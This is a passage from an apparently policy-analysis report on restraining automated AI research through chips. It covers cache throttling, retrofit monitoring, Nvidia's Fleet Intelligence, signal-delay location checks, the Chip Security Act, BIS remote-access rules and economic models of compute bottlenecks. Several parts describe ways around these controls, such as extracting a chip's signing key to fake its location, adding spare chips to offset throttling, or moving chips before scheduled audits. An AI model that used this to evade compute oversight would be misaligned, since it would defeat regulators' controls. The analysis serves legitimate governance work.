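Text generation reverses this pattern because the chip does little arithmetic with each piece of data it fetches. A large cache helps little, but a longer wait for data leaves the chip idle because it has too little other work to do.

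The best control therefore depends on the mix of work. Suppose a service spends 20 percent of its time reading prompts and 80 percent generating text. Shrinking the cache would make the whole job take about 1.8 times as long, while delaying requests to the cache would make it take about 4.2 times as long. Using both would make it take about five times as long if their effects were independent. In the simulations, the effects of most pairs of controls overlapped, so the second control slowed the work less than it would have alone. A few pairs reinforced each other, such as a smaller cache combined with slower main memory during prompt reading.

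The controls need little added hardware. Even at 40 transistors per flip-flop, the largest would need fewer than half a million transistors, on a chip with tens of billions. The controls are also fast. At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, 5,000 cycles take about 3.5 microseconds and 80,000 take about 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani give the longer time as about 50 milliseconds, which is roughly a thousand times too high. Shrinking the cache takes longest to work because data already in the disabled part stays usable until the chip replaces it. All these times are negligible compared with the time it would take to detect a problem and decide what to do.

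### What the simulations did not test

Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. They expect similar results on newer chips, which have the same basic kinds of memory, but acknowledge that the exact figures could differ. They added up results for the main calculations in inference for three language models, without running a complete service. They didn't test training. Like prompt reading, training processes large batches, so the controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow training too, but nobody has measured by how much.

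The controls also require new silicon, so they would reach data centers only as new chips replaced old ones.

Ma and Forzani leave detection to others. Their system needs a trigger, either from a circuit on the chip that recognizes dangerous behavior or from a trusted authority that sends a signed command. The circuit depends on advances in understanding what AI models do internally, and an owner might block the command. Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker with physical access cannot alter the circuits.

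Ma and Forzani also argue that software could not recover much of the lost speed, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the available hardware. An AI system could still switch to a smaller model, but they consider that a success because the smaller model would be less capable. However, an owner with spare chips could use more of them. If throttling makes a job take five times as long, five times as many chips could restore the original output.

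### Harm to permitted work

The table compares the strictest connection limit discussed above, the deepest throttling and a full stop.

| Work | 100 KB per second between pods | Throttling to one-eighth of a resource | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Very slow with current methods | Probably slower, but untested | Halted |
| Experiments within one pod | Little change if the data is already there | Probably slower, but untested | Halted |
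| Research agents and text chatbots | Little change | Up to about five times slower | Halted |
| Image and video services | Often unusable | Untested | Halted |
| Scientific computing | Little change within a pod, potentially severe across pods | Usually much less affected than language models | Halted |

Ma and Forzani tested the last row's throttling on six programs for scientific computing, graphics and converting data between formats. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed language models. The shared-memory control also had little effect on most of them, except for one physics simulation that depended heavily on that memory. Disabling some of the chip's cores slowed nearly every program.

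A connection limit is the better choice for a regulator who wants to stop large training runs and keep chatbots available, but it is a poor way to slow automated research. Throttling does slow research agents, but it slows customers' requests to the same model just as much. A company could also respond by favoring research, as it could under a compute budget. If research used 40 percent of a company's compute and throttling then cut total output to one-fifth, the company could stop serving customers and still do half as much research as before.

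Milder throttling would reduce the work lost to false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored chips, a classifier wrongly flagged 303. Halting them all would remove 303 chips' worth of permitted work, and running them at half speed would remove about 152. At one-fifth speed the loss would be about 242, not much better than a halt, though users would still get answers, slowly.

Throttling could also reduce the harm when a licensing system fails. CNAS describes licenses that either slow a chip or turn it off when they expire. With slowing, a hospital whose renewal arrived late could keep working at reduced speed while it fixed the problem. But an owner who deliberately refused to renew could also keep computing at that speed.

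## What can be added to chips already deployed

Throttling circuits and embedded license blocks need new silicon, so they can't restrain the chips that AI companies already own, which could stay in use for years. The companies can still add some of the other mechanisms to those chips, if they agree to or can be compelled to.

### Five levels of retrofit

| What the owner adds | Examples | What it requires |
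|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Billing records, customer checks, inspections | Cooperation from the cloud provider or access to the site |
| A software agent on the server | Telemetry classifiers, inventory and location reports | An owner who installs the agent and leaves it running |
| Signed firmware | Offline licenses, snapshots of model weights | A manufacturer that writes and signs the update, and an owner who installs it |
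| Devices outside the chip | Current probes, network taps, slower cables between racks | Physical access, and someone to guard the devices |
| New chips | Embedded license blocks, hardened security modules, cache throttling | A new chip design and years of purchases |

A software agent is the quickest to install but the easiest to deceive, because it runs on a server the owner controls. Signed firmware is harder to alter, but it can only use circuits the chip already has. For example, it can count clock cycles, but it can't add more of the permanent fuses that record used licenses.

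External devices avoid this limit and can work with chips of any age or brand. Their cost is mostly labor, since a crew has to visit every site.

A100s predate Nvidia's confidential computing, so a data center full of them can't provide the same evidence about its software as one with newer chips, even if its owner cooperates fully.

### Why an owner can refuse

An installed AI chip keeps working without its manufacturer's permission. Its firmware has no expiry date, and the owner decides whether to replace it. Rollback protection prevents a return to an older version only after the owner has installed the newer one. Firmware licensing therefore depends on owners choosing to install the firmware that introduces it.

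Attestation can at least reveal a refusal, because a chip's signed report identifies the firmware it loaded. Someone then needs a way to penalize the refusal.

A manufacturer's main leverage over chip owners is the supply of new chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must join Nvidia's tracking system to become official partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia could probably also require an update before providing future software or repairs, though an owner content with its current software could hold out for a long time.

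Governments can attach conditions to chip exports. CNAS suggests firmware licenses for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, with each license tied to the terms of the export permit. That works best before the chips leave the country. For chips already installed domestically, a government would have to order the owner to accept the firmware update and enforce the order with fines or seizure.

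All of this leverage is weaker against someone who needs nothing more from the manufacturer. A smuggler has no partner status to lose, and a company that expected its existing chips to put it far ahead of its rivals might accept losing access to the next generation.

### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring large groups of GPUs, is the clearest example of a retrofit in use. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, the software is free to customers and supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

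The customer installs an agent on each server. The agent collects readings such as GPU utilization, memory bandwidth, power draw, temperature and the state of the NVLink connections, then sends them to a cloud service. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check whether GPUs are genuine and run approved firmware. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that this feature covers Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On older Hopper chips, such as the H100, the agent collects telemetry without the same cryptographic proof.

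The system was originally optional for customers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was therefore unlikely to do much against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for non-US "neoclouds", which are cloud providers that specialize in AI computing. IANS reports that Nvidia said the purpose is to verify the identity and location of its products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

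Nvidia said the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small share of the world's supply. By Clymer's figures, Google alone had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s in late 2025. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be.

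TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

It is also unclear how much Nvidia itself can see. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as writing that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory." But TecnoAndroid says Nvidia manages the cloud service that receives the telemetry, and Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see when chips appear in forbidden regions. These accounts would be compatible if Nvidia hosts the data but customers control who may look at it. That explanation also fits Tom's Hardware's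 report that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

TechCrunch's second point holds in either case. A smuggled GPU doesn't appear in the system if its new owner never installs the agent. Suppose a neocloud bought 5,000 GPUs and its account shows only 4,200. An auditor with the sales records would know to ask about the other 800, which might be in China, in a warehouse or in a repair shop. Without those records, the auditor wouldn't know that any were missing.

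Jacobs reports that Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence only for monitoring, with no way to disable a chip or change its behavior remotely. Its listed functions cover health, performance, inventory, location and integrity, but not workload classification. However, it collects several of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, so someone could probably build a classifier on top of it.

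### How signal delay limits a chip's location

GPS signals are too weak to pass through data-center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual alternative is the timed challenge that a licensing authority could also use, in which a trusted "landmark" server measures how long the chip takes to send a signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

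d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300 kilometers per millisecond) and t is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. Dividing by two accounts for the return trip.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometers away. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometers and the chip could be in southern China. A busy network can also slow the reply, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

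The chip has to sign quickly for this to work. A reply that took 1.2 seconds, as attestation did in the EnclaveX test, would be consistent with any location on Earth. A firmware update could add a faster response at an estimated cost of under $1 million, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The landmarks would cost more, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

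CSIS reports critics' concern that operators could fool location checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. This is a serious problem for methods that rely on a network address, but much less so for those that use the reply's delay to calculate a maximum distance, because all three tricks slow the reply and make the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would need to reply faster than light could make the trip. The more realistic attack is to extract the chip's private key and use it to sign replies from a computer near the landmark. A corrupt landmark could also report false times.

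Some of CSIS's other objections are harder to answer. AI chips have no internet connection of their own, some data centers deliberately keep their machines offline, and large cloud companies leave some chips unused for long periods. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. Precision can also be a problem near borders. A chip in a Hanoi data center, less than 200 kilometers from China, would have to reply to a nearby landmark within about a millisecond.

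Location checks are probably most useful for deciding what to inspect. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the checks would separate exported chips that very likely haven't been smuggled from those that deserve investigation. He thinks BIS currently has no idea which chips to investigate first.

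Even a perfect location check doesn't show what work a chip is doing. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

### Whether location checks are ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview with US congressman Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the measures by saying "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

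Other evidence supports Foster. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of chips across its data centers for security. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia privately demonstrated its own version of these checks before launching Fleet Intelligence. According to TRT World, the demonstrated version estimated location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia.

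The basic method therefore seems feasible. The industry association has a better case when it calls the method untested, at least on a global scale and against owners who are trying to defeat it. Google's example doesn't test the method against such owners, because Google has no reason to falsify the locations of its own chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Foster and other lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in March 2026 that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

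Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final defense bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The most detailed recent version is congressman Bill Huizenga's June proposal for the House defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism doesn't have to be on the chip. Periodic audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks based on signal delay would each qualify. The department could require different mechanisms for different countries and companies.

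The Act would do little to restrain AI research, for several reasons in Huizenga's text:

- It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or geofencing (a lock that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area).
- It does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.
- Its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States.

The last of these excludes every American data center, including those where US companies automate their own research. The requirement also applies to exports and transfers, so it would probably not cover a chip that was already abroad and stayed with the same owner. The department could still verify that chip's location.

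Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, such as protection against tampering, and up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if the Act passed in December 2026, it might not produce better mechanisms until about four years later. Rehman also objects that the Act requires only periodic audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, so surprise visits would work better.

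### Stopping unlicensed chips from starting

Foster originally planned a bill that would both track exported chips and prevent them from booting without a proper license under export controls, as he told Reuters in May 2025. Reuters described the second aim as more technically complex. The Chip Security Act addresses tracking but does not require a mechanism to prevent booting.

In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Newsroom America reports that the bill would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and that these would be verified before a chip could connect. The proposal is close to the offline licensing designs discussed earlier, and much closer to a tool for slowing research than anything in the current Act. Foster has not yet published the bill's text, so it is unclear whether it would cover chips inside the United States or chips already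 installed.

If the law covered installed chips, it would have to punish owners who refused to install the locking firmware. Manufacturers could lock new chips at the factory, but an H100 already in an Ohio data center would stay unlocked until its owner installed the firmware.

### A rule that reaches chips through their owners

A government can also restrict how installed chips are used without changing them. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data center. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

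The BIS rule requires a license when a data center gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. If each chip ran at 40 percent of a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, that many chips would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

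Under the rule, chips already installed abroad can later need a license if their use changes, for example because the owner signs a large Chinese customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

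The license here is a legal permission, and the chips keep running without it. Compliance depends on data centers checking who owns their customers, and on suppliers asking about those checks before they sell more hardware. The data centers' role resembles the one Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers, but its purpose is narrower.

The rule depends mostly on who the customer is, though it includes one condition about the work. Jones Day notes that it also requires a license when someone uses remote access to train models for the restricted companies. The rule has no category for automated research, and it does not cover an American laboratory using American chips for itself.

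Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to advise companies that export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists that bill among the proposals before Congress. If a court struck down the rule before the bill passed, the restriction on existing chips would end.

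### China's objections and Nvidia's denial

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulators cited claims by American experts that someone could track users through the chips or disable the chips remotely.

Nvidia says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in. TRT World reports that Chinese regulators also questioned whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia again denied.

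A location check based on delay doesn't need a backdoor, because the server never sees any of the customer's data. CNAS likewise argues that on-chip governance can work without secret monitoring. But the Chinese concern goes beyond secrecy, because an operating license could be completely public, with its code open to inspection, and still let whoever signs the licenses shut down a Chinese data center. This objection to licensing is correct, and good engineering can't remove it. The only available response is to share control of the signing keys, and China might not accept that either.

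CSIS warns that even mild tracking could push buyers toward other suppliers. It compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip backed by the US National Security Agency that gave the government access to the keys. Foreign companies responded by advertising products without it. The comparison fits remote off-switches fairly well but seems unfair to location checks, which give nobody access to a customer's data. Buyers may not care about the difference. If they switched to chips from Huawei, for example, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to track the chips.

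### How long the old chips remain

If work on secure on-chip mechanisms started now, they would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. This assumes development takes 18 months to 4 years, as CNAS estimated, and deployment takes another 4 years, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

Growth helps, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. If total installed compute grows by a factor of g each year, every new chip has the mechanism and nobody retires an old one, the share of compute without it after t years is

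s = 1 / g^t

Suppose installed compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After two years the total is 6.25 times what it was, and the old chips supply 1/6.25 of it, or 16 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

| Years after new chips get the mechanism | Growth of 1.5 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% | 29% |
| 2 | 44% | 16% | 8% |
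| 3 | 30% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 1% |

A fall in the share of chips without the mechanism can give a false sense of progress, because all of the old chips still run. If the world had 10 million H100-class chips when the mechanism was introduced, it would still have 10 million chips without the mechanism two years later. That is enough for 1,000 clusters of 10,000 chips, and each cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

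The calculation also starts only when protected chips begin to ship. At the same growth rate, 18 months of development would leave about four times as much unprotected compute as there is today. Four years would leave 39 times as much, if growth continued that long. An early mechanism with some flaws could therefore be more useful than a better one that arrives years later, if manufacturers can correct the flaws by updating the firmware. CNAS also suggests that governments could require the security features in new chips soon and decide later whether to use them.

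Owners usually retire old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space. A mechanism that restricted only new chips would weaken the incentive to retire old ones. A company could run its customer services on the new chips and keep the old ones for research agents and small experiments, which don't need the latest hardware. Unrestricted old chips would also sell for more second-hand, and they would get more done each year as algorithms improved.

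## Whether limits on chips limit software progress

Even a limit that worked on every chip would slow automated AI research only if the research depends on how many chips it can use. The case for chip restraints rests on three premises:

1. Automated research needs chips.
2. Fewer usable chips mean slower research.
3. The limit still binds as methods change.

AI research almost certainly needs chips, but researchers disagree widely about how much a shortage would slow it. Some kinds of limit would remain much more effective than others if methods changed.

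### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

An automated researcher is an inference workload, so it needs chips just as its experiments do. If a company of AI researchers lost half its chips, it would lose half its staff as well as half its experiments, whereas a company of human researchers would keep all its staff.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run if expert-level systems needed no more compute to run than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models write about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. That works out to 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Halving the chips would still leave 10 million, thousands of times as many researchers as a frontier company employs now.

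Thinking also takes much less computation than testing ideas. With the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, a working day of 5 × 10^5 tokens takes 10^17 FLOP, or about four minutes on one H100-class chip at 40 percent of its peak. An experiment of 10^22 FLOP uses as much computation as 100,000 such days. Real agents also read a lot of text and use chips less efficiently, but even if their work took ten times as much chip time, the experiment would still equal 10,000 days of work.

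Companies have so far used most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. But the balance is shifting, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, and its current size isn't public.

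Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A company that evaded enforcement by hiding a few servers could therefore keep some of its AI researchers running, but it would have little compute for their experiments.

### What unlimited researchers could achieve

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applies a standard one to AI research:

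Y = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labor (human or AI) and K is compute for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The two weights of 0.5 mean that the same small increase in either input would currently speed up progress equally. The substitution parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of either input limits the pace of progress, however much the other grows.

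Suppose ρ = −0.2 and K stays at 1. A thousand times as much labor makes progress about 10 times faster, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times faster. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) × K = 0.5^(−5) × K = 32 × K

Unlimited labor could therefore speed up progress by at most about 30-fold. This ceiling is proportional to K, the compute for experiments, so halving K halves the ceiling.

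| ρ | Fastest possible pace with today's compute | With half | With a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 16 | 3.2 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 512 | 102 |
| 0 | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

A chip limit can be useful even if ρ is not well below zero, because AI labor also runs on chips. The ceiling leaves this effect out because it assumes unlimited labor. The next table applies the same formula to a company with 1,000 times today's research labor, nearly all of it AI. It shows how much progress slows when a rule halves one input or both.

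| What the rule halves | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 14% slower | 29% | 49% |
| Compute for experiments | 43% slower | 29% | 1% |
| Both | 50% slower | 50% | 50% |

Halving all research chips halves the pace of progress whatever the value of ρ, because halving every input to the formula halves its output. A regulator who limits total compute therefore doesn't need to know ρ. A rule that limits only research agents is riskier, since it would achieve little if experiments are the bottleneck.

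The limit also works only if the company can't make up the loss by taking chips away from customers, and every compute budget has this weakness. The formula makes the pace of progress proportional to the combined research input. If doubling that input less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work, then halving the chips reduces the pace by less than half.

### Estimates of the bottleneck

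Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates come from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing, and he thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Factory studies compare slightly different mixes of labor and equipment, whereas automated research could multiply labor many thousands of times. The studies also count workers without allowing for them to become smarter or think faster. A company with abundant AI labor could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones.

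Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The usual reply is that only experiments near the size of a frontier model are informative, and that efficiency gains don't allow more of these because companies use the gains to train better frontier models. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments companies can run has probably fallen over the past decade, because their largest training runs grew faster than their supply of chips, yet progress did not slow.

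A commenter on Davidson's note raised a different objection to low values of ρ. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labor has grown by three or four at most. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, labor should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson agreed that this was a strong argument against the simple formula but considered it weaker against a version that counts near-frontier experiments.

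Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and they estimated how strongly the companies responded by buying more compute per employee. This response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ, where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

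Using raw compute, they found σ = 2.58, or ρ of about 0.6. At that value, doubling wages relative to the price of compute is associated with about six times as much compute per employee, and labor can easily replace experiments. When they instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

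The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how one counts experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. The data are also weak, since Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. They acknowledge that the near-frontier result could be badly wrong if this ratio changed much.

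If experiments must be close in size to the models they are meant to improve, halving a company's chips would halve the number of experiments it could run near today's frontier size. But the company could run as many experiments as before by settling for smaller models, and its research on those models could continue at the old pace.

### Past discoveries and the chips they used

Another approach is to look at how much compute earlier discoveries took. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the total operations used to develop each improvement and the speed of the hardware its inventors used.

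Even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods on the list, as would a cap of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't need to train a model to check the result. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, was developed on hardware that could perform about 50,000 trillion operations per second, equal to roughly 50 H100s.

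Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He may underestimate their effect. He counted only the experiments that appeared in the final papers, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at full scale. He also identified which discoveries a cap would have put out of reach, but not how long the others would have taken if every team had shared one small budget. Among discoveries that took a significant amount of computation, the total compute per discovery also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median such discovery in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 chip-hours.

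How much a discovery improves efficiency may also depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some innovations give modest gains in small models and very large ones at the frontier. Developers who kept scaling up saw efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of smaller models gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers could also easily overlook such an innovation in a small experiment, so a company without large training runs might discard its best ideas.

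Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from improvements in data quality. A chip limit would restrict synthetic data, which takes inference to produce, but not data that a company buys from human experts.

### Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips

The strongest challenge to limits on chips is that software progress might accelerate even without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes this case. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and finds that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If AI systems did all the research, that would be enough for the feedback loop between better AI and faster research to keep speeding up. Eth and Davidson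 conclude that rules based on compute would need to be extended, because rapid software progress would make compute a poor guide to what the leading developers' systems can do.

Chan and colleagues express the condition for acceleration in terms of r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, doubling the research workforce eventually more than doubles software quality, and the feedback loop speeds up. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. Central estimates of r from historical data on three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9.

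To see how quickly progress could accelerate, they use this equation:

dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β + 1)

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. λ measures how strongly the pace responds to more researchers, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and r = λ / β. The constant c depends on how many AI researchers the company can run at a given software quality. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01.

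With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double today. Nine doublings then take 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, fast enough to make a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI systems already do all the research, that r stays constant, and that neither compute nor data becomes a bottleneck. It can't show that chip limits would fail, because it assumes that compute for experiments never runs short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of the same loop, also leaves out this bottleneck.

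The estimates of r are also uncertain, and the 90 percent intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1. Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the apparent software progress may be due to hardware. If so, the true r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. They also say it might be higher, partly because most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the estimates, have openly acknowledged the problem. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the debate's data and assumptions as "shakier than most people realize."

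The equation can still give a rough estimate of a chip limit's effect. If half the chips run half the researchers, c falls by a factor of 2^1.40, or about 2.6. Every doubling then takes 2.6 times as long, so the 17 months become about 45. In Whitfill and Wu's model, λ is at most 1, and at 1 a halving would double the time to 34 months. In both cases, if r stays above 1, a one-time cut delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

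Some evidence suggests that the loop can't yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9 percent per point and is rising. While the gain stays below the threshold, software progress can't keep accelerating without more chips or more people, so a freeze on new chips would restrain it more than it would above the threshold. This is a reason to have limits ready early, though the gap between the two numbers is small compared with the uncertainty in both.

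### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

A fixed allowance buys more capability as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year and a regulator cuts a company's compute to a share s of what it was, the company can train models as good as before the cut after

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g) years

With threefold software gains each year, a company would offset a halving of its allowance in about 7.6 months (0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years). If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast, they would achieve ten years of such gains in one year, or about 59,000-fold (3^10). The company would then offset the cut in about 23 days.

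| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to offset a cut to one-half | Time to offset a cut to one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |
| 59,000-fold | 23 days | 11 weeks |

Published estimates cover most of this range. Cunningham and colleagues report that the usual figure for pre-training is threefold a year, and that a recent estimate for the whole development process is tenfold. Barnett's 2026 paper gives a range from threefold to 60-fold. The 1.5-fold row is based on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate a 1.5-fold gain for small models and a 2.5-fold gain at the frontier. A cap tight enough to keep a company at small scale might therefore lose its effect more slowly than the usual threefold figure implies.

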